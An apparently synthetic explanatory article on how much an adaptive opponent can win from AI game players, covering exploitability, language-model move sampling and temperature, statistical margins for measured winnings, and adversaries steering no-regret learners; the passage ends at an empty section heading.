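# How much an adaptive opponent can win from AI players in repeated games

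## Repeated games, best responses and exploitability

Exploitability is a measure from game theory of how much a player can expect to lose to the opponent best able to beat it. Researchers use it to judge game-playing programs and, more recently, language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It matters most when the same two sides play each other many times, because an opponent can learn a player's habits over enough rounds and sometimes provoke them. The AI player is the learning algorithm or language model whose losses are being measured, and the adversary is the opponent trying to win from it. An adaptive adversary changes its play based on what it has observed of the AI player, while a fixed adversary follows the same rule against every player.

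### The game and its strategies

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand and still shows most of the theory. Each side picks a move without seeing the other's. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, which gives the AI player these payoffs:

| AI player's move | Adversary plays rock | Adversary plays paper | Adversary plays scissors |
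|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The adversary's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed. A game is zero-sum if the two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. In a general-sum game, such as bargaining, they don't have to, so both sides can gain or lose together.

In a repeated game, the same players play one game repeatedly and add up their payoffs. The history is the record of all moves so far. Matches can be long. For example, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 1,000-round matches in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, taking that length from two programming competitions of the early 2000s.

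A player who always plays the same move has a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the moves, say rock half the time and paper half the time, and its expected payoff is the average of the payoffs in the table, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The best response to a strategy is whatever earns the most against it. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) point out in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that when two moves tie for best, any mixture of them is also a best response. So an adversary who knows the AI player's mixed strategy has no need to randomise, because some single move will do as well as any mixture.

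A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. A player's equilibrium value is its expected payoff per round when both players play an equilibrium, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff, and that a player who keeps to an equilibrium strategy can expect at least that payoff against any opponent.

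### Exploitability of a mixed strategy

Suppose the AI player draws every move from the same distribution, playing rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2. The adversary knows these probabilities but not the next draw.

- Always paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a round.
- Always rock beats scissors a fifth of the time and loses to paper three times in ten. It earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.
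- Always scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Paper is the best response, and the AI player loses 0.3 a round to it. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the usual definition of exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game:

exploitability = the adversary's best-response payoff − the adversary's equilibrium value

That makes 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 for this player. The subtraction matters in games whose rules favour one side, because the favoured side would earn something even against perfect play. Subtracting that amount keeps the advantage from counting as the other side's mistake.

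The example also shows why the choice of opponent matters in a test. The same AI player wins 0.1 a round against an opponent that always plays rock and 0.2 a round against one that always plays scissors. Someone who ran only those two matches would think it was a decent player.

The three payoffs, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, add up to zero, as they do against any mixed strategy. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, then paper earns the adversary r − s, rock earns s − p and scissors earns p − r, and these terms cancel when added. So unless all three payoffs are zero, at least one is positive and the adversary has a winning move. They are all zero only when r, p and s are equal, so playing each move with probability one third is the only mixed strategy that no adversary can exploit.

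The same arithmetic explains why uniform play wins nothing. It averages zero against every move, so it gains nothing even from an opponent who always plays rock, whom paper would beat every round. Lanctot and colleagues tested players against 43 old competition programs, several of them deliberately weak. The uniform player averaged 0.00 points per match, while the strongest of the old programs averaged about 288. To win anything from a weak opponent, a player has to favour some move, which an opponent can then exploit. For example, playing paper with probability 0.4 and the other two moves with probability 0.3 each earns 0.1 a round against an opponent who always plays rock, but loses 0.1 a round to one who switches to scissors.

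### Exploitability of a policy

So far the AI player has ignored the history, but most interesting players use it. A policy is a rule that takes the history of play and gives a mixed strategy, the probabilities for the next move. Learning algorithms are policies, including no-regret learners, whose average payoff approaches that of the best single move in hindsight.

When players can use the history of play, the overall frequency of a program's moves can be badly misleading. One of the old competition programs cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. It plays each move a third of the time, as the equilibrium requires, but an adversary who has spotted the cycle wins every round. Another always plays the move that beats its opponent's previous one. An adversary who has just played rock expects paper and plays scissors, then expects rock and plays paper, then expects scissors and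 plays rock. Repeating this sequence wins every round after the first, and the losing program again plays each move equally often.

The adversary's best response to a policy is also a policy. The exploitability of a policy is the highest average payoff per round that any adversary policy can achieve against it, minus the adversary's equilibrium value. When the AI player uses the same mixed strategy regardless of history, this definition gives the same value as the single-round one, so the player in the example above still has an exploitability of 0.3.

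When the AI player reacts to the adversary's moves, the best response has to look ahead. Suppose an AI player uses the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 mixture in odd-numbered rounds. In even-numbered rounds, it plays rock if the adversary has just played scissors, and otherwise mixes evenly. An adversary that considers only the present round plays paper in the odd rounds and earns 0.3, then earns 0 in the even ones, for an average of 0.15 per round. An adversary that looks one round further plays scissors in the odd rounds, losing 0.2, to make the AI player choose rock next. It then plays paper and earns 1. Its average of 0.4 per round is the exploitability of this policy.

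Finding the best response to a complicated policy is usually infeasible. Each round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds already allow about 3.5 billion histories. Lanctot and colleagues therefore approximated exploitability by running many opponents against a player and taking the best result any opponent achieved. Apart from random variation in the results, this gives a lower bound on the player's true exploitability.

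### How a language model chooses a move

A conventional game-playing algorithm computes its move probabilities directly, but a language model takes in and returns text, so the experimenter has to put the game into words. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a typical setup for 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, where the prompt gave the rules and the history of choices and asked for the next choice. The researchers also renamed the moves, because earlier work had found that models may favour certain words or numbers whatever the game. Including the history lets the model react to earlier rounds, so it is following a policy. If the prompt omits the history and each round begins a new conversation, the model plays the same mixed strategy each time.

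The randomness comes from how a model writes. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. If the reply is a single token naming a move, the probabilities of the three possible names are the model's mixed strategy for that prompt.

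A setting called temperature reshapes those probabilities before the draw. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, explains its effect: values below one concentrate the probability on the likeliest tokens, values above one spread it out, and at zero the likeliest token always wins. In formal terms the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a model whose probabilities at temperature 1 are those of the running example, this gives:

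| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Raising a model's temperature makes it less exploitable in rock-paper-scissors, because flattening the distribution of its moves brings it closer to the equilibrium of one third each. It does not help in games where the equilibrium is uneven. Foster tested models on matching pennies, a two-move game in which one side wins by matching and the other by mismatching. Foster altered the prizes so that, in one version, the mismatching side should choose a given move only one time in eight. Higher temperatures pushed the models' choices towards one half.

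Many current models can also write out a long passage of reasoning before they name a move. The model samples every token of that reasoning, so its mixed strategy is the distribution of final answers across all the passages it might have written. A single set of token probabilities doesn't give this distribution. The practical way to estimate it is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers, as Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) did in *Game of Thoughts*.

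Foster found that reasoning made models' choices more deterministic. In a task with no opponent, the prompt gave the models the probabilities with which to choose between two letters. When the probabilities were unequal, two of the models, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, reasoned and then picked the likelier letter in all 3,840 of their replies, even when told to choose it only two times in three.

A language model's token probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including details irrelevant to the game. Foster wrote twelve versions of each prompt, changing the letters that stood for the moves and the order in which they were listed, but keeping the payoffs and hence the equilibrium the same. In the version of matching pennies whose equilibrium is an even mix for both sides, Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered and playing the side that wants to match, chose the first-listed move in all 1,440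 replies. Each move was listed first in half the prompts, so the model's pooled choices split exactly evenly, but an adversary that knew the order would have won every round. An exploitability figure therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and particular sampling settings, and in a repeated game the prompt grows with every round.

### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, the adversary's winnings equal the AI player's losses, but experiments with language models often use games that aren't zero-sum. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, using the scoring from an experiment on people. In equilibrium, both sides still play each move a third of the time, but each now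 earns an average of two thirds of a point per round. If the AI player that chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 faces an adversary that always plays paper, the adversary earns an average of 1.3 points per round, about 0.63 above its equilibrium value. The AI player earns 0.1, about 0.57 below its own.

That gap is small, but in other games one figure can be positive while the other is negative. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect. An adversary that defects against an AI player who always cooperates earns 4 more than its equilibrium value, and the AI player earns 1 less. If the adversary instead persuades a wary AI player to cooperate and cooperates in return, both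 earn 2 more than their equilibrium values. It would be odd to call the second case exploitation, but the adversary's gain alone would not rule that out, so studies of general-sum games need to report both the adversary's gain and the AI player's loss.

Anyone who measures losses from an equilibrium also needs to say which equilibrium they use, since general-sum games may have several with different payoffs. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of a couple who want to see a film together but prefer different films. The game has three equilibria, which pay one partner 2, 1 and 2/3 points. If that partner averages 1 point a round, they have lost 1 point compared with the first equilibrium, broken even with the second and gained 1/3 of a point over the third.

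## What an opponent's winnings reveal about exploitability

The extraction rate is the adversary's average payoff per round over a match, minus the average payoff it would get in equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an extraction rate too high to be luck means that the AI player is exploitable, and sets a minimum for how exploitable it is. An extraction rate of zero is little evidence that the player is hard to exploit, because a bad adversary gets zero or less against almost any player.

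### The lower bound

Because exploitability is a maximum over all adversaries, no adversary's expected extraction rate can exceed it. If some adversary can expect to win 0.2 a round, the player's exploitability is at least 0.2. This lower bound holds even if the adversary is simple and nobody understands why it wins.

A different limit comes from looking at the match one round at a time. Before each round, the AI player's policy turns the history into a mixed strategy. The adversary then picks its move without seeing the draw, so it can't expect more in that round than the best response to that mixed strategy would earn. That amount is the equilibrium value plus the one-round exploitability of the mixed strategy. Averaging over all the rounds gives:

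adversary's expected extraction rate ≤ average one-round exploitability along the path of play

The path of play is the series of histories that the match passes through. It depends on the opponent, because a player that reacts to its opponent will use different mixed strategies against different opponents.

The earlier player that answers scissors with rock in even-numbered rounds shows how the two limits differ. Against an adversary that plays paper in the odd rounds, the player's one-round exploitability alternates between 0.3 and 0. It averages 0.15, which is what that adversary wins per round. Against an adversary that plays scissors in the odd rounds, the player's one-round exploitability alternates between 0.3 and 1, averaging 0.65. That adversary wins only 0.4 per round, because it loses 0.2 in each odd round to set up the next one. The policy's exploitability is 0.4, so no adversary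 can win the full 0.65.

An adversary's winnings therefore give only a lower bound on a player's exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested two automated responders on very weak poker players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. The older responder, a search method designed for poker, found only 64.6% of the exploitability of a player that chose its actions at random. Their own responder, which learned by playing, found 98.9% of that player's exploitability, but only 69% for a player that called every bet. Because these responders can miss about a third of what such simple players could lose, low winnings against a sophisticated player are weak evidence that it is safe.

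Showing that a player can't lose much takes a different kind of evidence. In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. Someone who can inspect the policy can also limit the possible losses round by round. If the player's one-round exploitability is below 0.05 after every possible history, no adversary can expect to win more than 0.05 a round from it.

### How many rounds a result needs

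An opponent's actual winnings in a match include luck, so they can differ from its expected winnings. Against a player that chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, any opponent's payoff in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.82, so a lead of 15 points over 300 rounds, or 0.05 a round, would be unremarkable.

The rounds aren't independent, since both sides may react to what has happened, so the simplest statistical formulas don't apply. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, a standard result in probability theory, handles this. Call the luck in a round the difference between the adversary's actual payoff and what it could expect given the history and its own choice of play. That luck averages zero whatever came before. When payoffs lie between −1 and +1, the probability that luck adds more than m a round to the adversary's average over N rounds is at most exp(−Nm²/2).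 Setting that probability to 5% and solving for m gives a one-sided 95% margin:

m = √(2 ln 20 / N) ≈ 2.45 / √N

The margin is about 0.14 a round after 300 rounds, 0.077 after 1,000 and 0.045 after 3,000. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, an average win of 0.25 a round over 300 rounds supports a claim that exploitability is at least 0.11, while the same average over 3,000 rounds supports a claim of at least 0.20. The experimenter has to choose the number of rounds in advance, because stopping when the adversary is ahead would bias the result toward lucky runs.

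These margins are cautious because the inequality allows for the most variable payoffs possible within the range. For a player that mixes evenly, the normal approximation gives a narrower margin, about 0.078 after 300 rounds.

The margin supports a claim only about the player's average one-round exploitability on the path that this match took. The exploitability of the whole policy can be lower. For example, a player might toss a coin before the match and then either play rock in every round or mix evenly in every round. Its exploitability is about 0.5, but a competent adversary will win nearly every round in half of the matches. To put a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, the experimenter needs to play many separate matches and treat each match as one observation.

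### Choosing a response and scoring it

Many tests record the AI player's moves, then calculate which response would have done best against them. If the experimenter scores that response on the same moves, the result is too high.

Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, and in 30 recorded moves it plays 13 rocks, 9 papers and 8 scissors. Always playing paper would have won 13 times and lost 8 times, an apparent gain of 0.17 a round against a player that nobody can exploit. That is close to the average apparent gain from picking the best move afterwards, which is about 0.15 a round over 30 rounds and still about 0.05 over 300. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) relates this error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

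The remedy is to choose the response using one part of the data and score it on the other. Luck that made playing paper look good in the first part has no effect on the second, so the expected score against the even mixer is zero. Foster did this with language models, choosing the opponent's move using half of a model's replies and scoring it on the other half.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains that the split estimate is, on average, a lower bound on the true maximum. It may fall below the maximum because the first part of the data sometimes selects the wrong response. A single estimate can still be too high by chance, so it needs a margin for error. Splitting also leaves a smaller sample for each step. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes how to recover some of this loss by swapping the two parts, repeating the calculation and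 averaging the results.

Splitting a recording works when the AI player's moves didn't depend on the opponent's, as when a language model answers the same prompt many times in separate conversations. It can fail for a player that reacts, because the recorded moves were reactions to a different opponent. In that case the experimenter has to play the chosen response in new matches. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) did this for bargaining games. An automated search picked the most profitable instructions for the opponent, and 20 further games then measured what those instructions earned.

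An opponent that learns during the match avoids this problem because it chooses each move before seeing the reply that determines the move's score. Its total winnings, counting its early mistakes, therefore need no correction beyond a margin for sampling error.

The problem returns if someone runs several adversaries and reports only the best result. Lanctot and colleagues found that their evenly mixing player appeared to lose 9.3 points per 1,000-round match to the most successful of the 43 competition programs, although no program can expect to win anything from it. They attributed this partly to picking the maximum of noisy averages. The size of the loss roughly fits that explanation, since if each of the latest 50 evaluations they averaged was one match, the luckiest of 43 opponents would typically finish about 8 points ahead. A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of error among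 the opponents. For 43 opponents playing 1,000 rounds each, this raises the margin from 0.077 to about 0.12 a round.

### Why fixed adversaries find less

A fixed adversary follows a rule written without knowledge of the player, so it wins only if the player happens to have a weakness that the rule exploits. For example, against the player that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, always playing the same move wins one round of each cycle, ties one and loses one, so every fixed mixture of the three moves also earns zero on average. Yet the player's next move is certain in every round, so its one-round exploitability is 1, the highest possible value.

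Some fixed rules react to the previous move, but they do no better in general. The table gives their average payoffs against the cycling player and against one that cycles in the opposite direction, excluding the opening rounds.

| Adversary's rule | Player cycles rock, paper, scissors | Player cycles rock, scissors, paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the player's last move | −1 | +1 |
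| Play the move that beats its last move | 0 | −1 |
| Play the move that loses to its last move | +1 | 0 |
| Count what follows each move, then respond | +1 | +1 |

Each cycle has one simple rule that beats it completely, but the rule differs between cycles. An experimenter who used only the copying rule would conclude that one player is hopeless and the other unbeatable, even though they are equally exploitable.

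The adversary in the last row is adaptive. It counts what the player has done after rock, after paper and after scissors, and plays the move that beats the most likely next one. It sees rock followed by paper in round 2, paper followed by scissors in round 3 and scissors followed by rock in round 4. It wins every round from round 5 onwards. If it breaks even on average in the first four rounds, it earns 0.96 a round over 100 rounds and 0.99 over 300.

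In a sense this adversary also follows a rule set in advance, but its rule is to estimate the particular player's habits and respond to the estimate, so the same program can beat players with opposite habits. It can't win more than the exploitability limit. A fixed rule can also reach that limit if somebody already knows the best response to the player, whereas adaptation is a way of finding that response during play.

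Language models have produced sequences much like the cycling player's. In one of Foster's experiments, six models had to choose between two letters ten times, each with probability one half, while seeing a record of their own earlier choices. Five of them picked one particular letter close to half the time (49 to 55%), but they switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, so the first nine choices determined the tenth. This task had no opponent, but in matching pennies scored +1 and −1, an opponent that always bet on a switch would win between 0.6 and 0.98 a round from players that switched this often.

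An opponent trained to beat a specific program can also win more from it than existing programs do. Lanctot and colleagues measured the most that each of their 43 competition programs lost to any of the others, and the most it lost to any of eight learning algorithms trained to beat it alone. These losses averaged 316 points per match against the other programs and 420 against the trained algorithms, so the best existing opponent won about 75% as much as the best trained one. Several of the competition programs learn during a match, so a test against only the simplest fixed ones would probably show smaller losses. The trained algorithms' results are lower bounds on what an opponent could win.

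### When the player changes

A correct response can also become outdated if the AI player changes its strategy. Suppose the player cycles through rock, paper, scissors for 150 rounds, then reverses direction for the next 150. The right response to the original cycle is to play the move that loses to the player's last move. This wins every round before the reversal and ties every round after it, so an adversary that keeps using it averages about half a point per round.

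An adversary that keeps counting may do no better. The one in the table sees paper follow rock about 50 times before the reversal and scissors follow rock only about 50 times after it. That isn't enough to change its response, so it ties every remaining round and averages about 0.49. If it counts only the latest 30 rounds, it corrects itself about 16 rounds after the reversal and averages roughly 0.93. But estimates from 30 rounds are noisy when the player's habits are not perfectly regular.

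Researchers often test a frozen copy of the player so that it can't change during the test. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, the researchers saved versions of their Liar's Poker program, Solly, at different stages of its training and trained a separate opponent against each one. A frozen player is an easier target because it stays the same while the opponent learns. The result applies only to that saved version, so a program that keeps learning needs a new test.

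Judging a player's exploitability from an opponent's winnings is harder when the player adapts to that opponent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out that the only way to find out whether a strategy works against such a player may be to use it, and each use shows the player what the strategy does. Past wins can then overstate the chance of winning the next game. The same paper mentions Libratus, a poker program that computed new replies between sessions to the bet sizes its human opponents had used most. A bet size that was profitable one day might therefore not be profitable the next.

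### What an adaptive adversary can miss

Exploitability is what an adversary could win if it knew the player's policy from the first round. A real adversary has to learn about the policy, and it gives up winnings while it does. Learning an obvious weakness takes four rounds, as with the cycling player, but learning a subtle one can take the whole match. A player that chooses rock with probability 0.36 and each other move with probability 0.32 has an exploitability of 0.04. It takes about 1,700 rounds before the expected gap between how often it plays rock and how often it plays scissors is twice the standard error, so an adversary in a 300-round match is close to guessing. Even an adversary that knew the policy from the start would need about 3,700 rounds for its expected lead to reach the Azuma-Hoeffding margin.

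Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to learn to beat a player, so a player that is hard to exploit can score the same as one that is easy to exploit. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns. Both programs are maximally exploitable, so the researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

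An adversary may also look at too little of the history. Consider a player that repeats this nine-move sequence: rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, scissors, paper. Each move is followed equally often by rock, paper and scissors, so any fixed rule that considers only the player's last move earns zero over a full cycle. But the last two moves determine the next one. By round 11, an adversary that tracks pairs of moves has seen what follows each of the nine pairs, and it wins every round after that. One of the old competition programs plays a fixed sequence of this kind. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) calls an adversary memory-bounded if it looks back a limited number of rounds, and oblivious if it ignores the player's past actions.

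An adversary that looks further back needs more data. If it keeps a separate record for every combination of both sides' moves, it has 9 records to fill when it looks back one round, 81 for two rounds and 729 for three. A 300-round match is too short to provide even one example for each of the 729. An adversary that assumes less about the player therefore isn't automatically stronger, at least over matches of ordinary length.

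Perfect prediction isn't enough either if the adversary considers only the current round. Against the player that answers scissors with rock, such an adversary may never discover that it could win more, because it never plays scissors in an odd round and so never sees the reply.

Finally, the player can mislead an adversary. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) describes several ways a model of another player can be wrong. The other player may be improving, may have looked unusual by chance in a small sample, or may have started with a false pattern to profit from the response to it. The paper shows that small errors do little harm. In rock-paper-scissors, if the adversary's estimate of every probability is within 0.01 of the truth, its expected payoff is within 0.03 of what it calculated. Large errors are more serious because a full best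 response to a wrong model can itself be highly exploitable.

More elaborate modelling of an opponent can make a program more exploitable. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave a card-playing program a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. The program's exploitability in a small version of poker rose from 0.91 to 1.21, which they attribute to the component's vulnerability to deception.

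An adversary's losing every round does not show how safe the AI player is. Suppose the adversary always plays the best response to the player's past move frequencies, and the AI player knows this. The player can then work out the adversary's next move from the history and beat it every time. This is counter-exploitation, which means winning from an adversary by predicting how it will try to exploit you. The adversary's extraction rate is −1, the worst possible. But the history also fully determines the AI player's own moves, so another adversary that recognised this strategy would win every round, and the player's exploitability is 1.

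## Opponents that steer no-regret learning algorithms

An adversary's moves change what a learning algorithm plays later, so an adversary that knows the algorithm can accept a slightly lower payoff now to steer the algorithm towards moves that benefit the adversary more. Common learning algorithms have a guarantee that keeps these gains small in a zero-sum game, but in a general-sum game the same guarantee allows large gains throughout the match.

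### External regret and Hedge

External regret measures how much better a learner would have done by playing one move throughout:

external regret = total payoff of the best single move in hindsight − the learner's actual total payoff

The regret calculation holds the adversary's moves fixed. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the adversary plays.

The most obvious learning rule, always playing the move that would have earned the most so far, fails this test. Like the earlier adversary that responded to past move frequencies, it loses every round of rock-paper-scissors to an opponent that predicts it, or 300 points in 300 rounds. Playing one of the three moves every round would have at least broken even against the same opponent moves, so the rule's regret is at least 300 points.

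Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, avoids this by shifting its probabilities gradually. It keeps a score for each move, which is the total that move would have earned so far, and then chooses at random:

probability of a move = exp(η × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(η × score) over all moves

The learning rate η controls how quickly the algorithm reacts. Suppose η is 0.086 and the adversary opens with ten rocks. The scores are 0 for rock, 10 for paper and −10 for scissors, so Hedge next plays them with probabilities of about 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11. A related algorithm, EXP3, works when the learner sees only the payoff of the move it made.

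The standard bound on Hedge's regret comes from tracking the quantity (1/η) × ln(sum of exp(η × score)). With n moves it starts at (ln n)/η, and it is never below the best move's score. If payoffs lie between −1 and +1, it rises in each round by at most the learner's expected payoff plus η/2. Adding up T rounds gives:

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2

The bound is smallest when η = √(2 ln n / T), where it equals √(2T ln n). For three moves and 300 rounds, the bound is 25.7 points, or about 0.086 points a round.

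### Why regret limits losses in a zero-sum game

Take any match of T rounds and count how often the adversary played each move. Those frequencies form a mixed strategy. Against any mixed strategy, the learner has some single move that earns at least its equilibrium value, so the best single move in hindsight earned at least T times that value. The learner's total falls short of the best move's by exactly its regret. In a zero-sum game, whatever the learner lacks the adversary has gained, so:

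adversary's extraction rate ≤ regret ÷ T

The proof uses only the adversary's move counts, so it holds however the adversary chose its moves and however much it knew about the algorithm. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this for every constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number. Against Hedge in 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, no adversary can expect to win more than 0.086 a round. That is less than the 0.14 a round an experimenter using the Azuma-Hoeffding margin would need to rule out luck in a match of that length.

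An adversary can still win something by repeating rock, scissors, paper against Hedge with η at 0.086. The first rock earns nothing on average, because Hedge starts with an even mix. Hedge then plays paper more often, so scissors earns an average of 0.030. After that, Hedge plays rock more often and scissors less often, so paper earns 0.057. Hedge's scores for the three moves are then back at zero, and the cycle can start again. The adversary averages 0.029 points a round, or 8.7 points over 300 rounds.

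*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls this kind of gain active surplus. It comes from the learner's delay in responding and grows with the learning rate. In rock-paper-scissors the bound can be tightened to η/2, about 0.043 a round, because the three scores always sum to zero, so the tracked quantity never ends below its starting value. The paper also shows that an adversary in a zero-sum game has little need to plan ahead. If it plays the best response to the learner's current mixture in every round, its total falls short of the best possible by at most the learner's regret bound.

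A smaller η would reduce these losses, but at η = 0, Hedge becomes the uniform player, which wins nothing even from a weak opponent. With η at 0.086, Hedge would win about 287 of the 300 points available from an opponent that always plays rock. In exchange for these winnings, it carries a small, known risk of loss. Algorithms with an explicit budget for losses extend this idea.

### What an adversary can earn by committing to a strategy

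In a general-sum game, low regret still means that the learner does about as well as its best single move would have. But it no longer limits how much the adversary gains, because those gains don't have to come from the learner.

The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the adversary can earn per round by publicly committing to a mixed strategy when the learner then plays a best response to it. If several responses tie, the learner is assumed to choose the one the adversary prefers. This value is never below what the adversary earns in a Nash equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game the two are equal. In the following game, each cell gives the adversary's payoff and then the learner's.

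| Adversary's move | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The adversary always scores one point more by playing top than by playing bottom. In the only equilibrium, the adversary therefore plays top, the learner plays left and the adversary scores 2. If the adversary could commit to playing each move half the time, the learner would score the same with left or right. If the learner broke the tie by playing right, the adversary would score 3.5 on average, which is the Stackelberg value.

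In a repeated game, the adversary doesn't have to announce its strategy. If it plays bottom with probability 0.51 in every round, the learner expects 0.51 from playing right and 0.49 from playing left, so each round of left adds 0.02 to its expected regret. A no-regret learner can therefore play left in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The adversary's average payoff approaches 3.49, which is 1.49 above its equilibrium value, while the learner's approaches 0.51 instead of the 1 it would get in equilibrium.

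Deng and colleagues prove that an adversary can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the match is long enough. The adversary only has to repeat one mixed strategy, and it doesn't need to know which algorithm the learner uses. The proof assumes that the learner has no weakly dominated moves. A move is weakly dominated if some mixture of the learner's other moves does at least as well against every move the adversary can make.

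The result also depends on having only one learner. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example with two learners who each earn 1 when their moves match and 0 when they don't. A third player earns 1 if the learners settle on one matching pair and 0 if they settle on the other. Both learners can have no regret while playing the second pair forever, so the third player can earn 0 even though its Stackelberg value, with ties broken in its favour, is 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for games with several learners, based on the worst pattern of correlated play they could settle into.

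### Getting more than the Stackelberg value

Some learners give up more than this because they weigh all past rounds equally. A mean-based learner rarely plays a move whose total score is well behind the best. Formally, a learner is γ-mean-based if, in a match of T rounds, it plays a move with probability at most γ whenever that move's score trails another's by more than γT. It is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. The common forms of Hedge and EXP3 are mean-based. For Hedge tuned to 300 rounds, γ is about 0.093, so the probability that it plays a move trailing by 28 points is less than one in ten.

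A move that did well early can stay ahead in total payoff long after it has stopped doing well. Deng and colleagues designed a game that exploits this. The version below uses 0.1 where theirs has a number that shrinks as the match gets longer. The adversary's payoff is again listed first.

| Adversary's move | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
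| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary can profit only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right. If it commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers middle and the adversary loses 2. If it commits to playing bottom half the time or less, its average payoff when the learner plays right is zero or less, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the match lasts 10,000 rounds and the adversary plays top for the first half and bottom for the second. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the move with the highest score, as a mean-based learner nearly does once the gaps between scores are large.

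| Rounds | Adversary plays | Learner plays | Final scores of left, middle and right | Adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

In the first phase, left gains a small lead and middle falls far behind. When the adversary switches to bottom, left loses its lead within 500 rounds. Middle is now the learner's best reply, worth 1 a round, but it takes the rest of the match to catch up. Until then, the learner plays right and the adversary collects 2 a round.

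The adversary averages 0.9 a round in a game whose Stackelberg value is 0. Hedge takes longer to settle on left at the start, and against Hedge with its standard learning rate the adversary would average about 0.79. In the original construction, the average approaches 1 as the match gets longer and the 0.1 shrinks.

The learner earned 500 points from left and then lost them, and it earned nothing from right, so its total was 0. Always playing middle or always playing right would also have earned 0, and always playing left would have lost 4,500, so the no-regret guarantee held. But the learner missed 4,500 points that it would have earned by playing middle in the last phase.

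The manipulation helps the adversary much more than it hurts the learner. In the equilibrium where the adversary plays top and the learner plays left, the adversary earns 0 a round and the learner earns 0.1. The manipulation raises the adversary's payoff by 0.9 and lowers the learner's by 0.1, so a test that recorded only the learner's losses would barely detect it.

The adversary also set all its moves in advance. It could do this because any mean-based learner responds to the same history in nearly the same way. By the usual definition it is a fixed adversary, though it was designed for mean-based learners.

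This works only if the learner has at least three moves to choose from. Deng and colleagues prove that if it has only two, no adversary can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run, even against a mean-based learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has two moves, defecting gives the learner a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the opponent plays, so a no-regret learner defects in nearly every round and an adversary can't get it to keep cooperating.

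### A seller facing a buyer that learns

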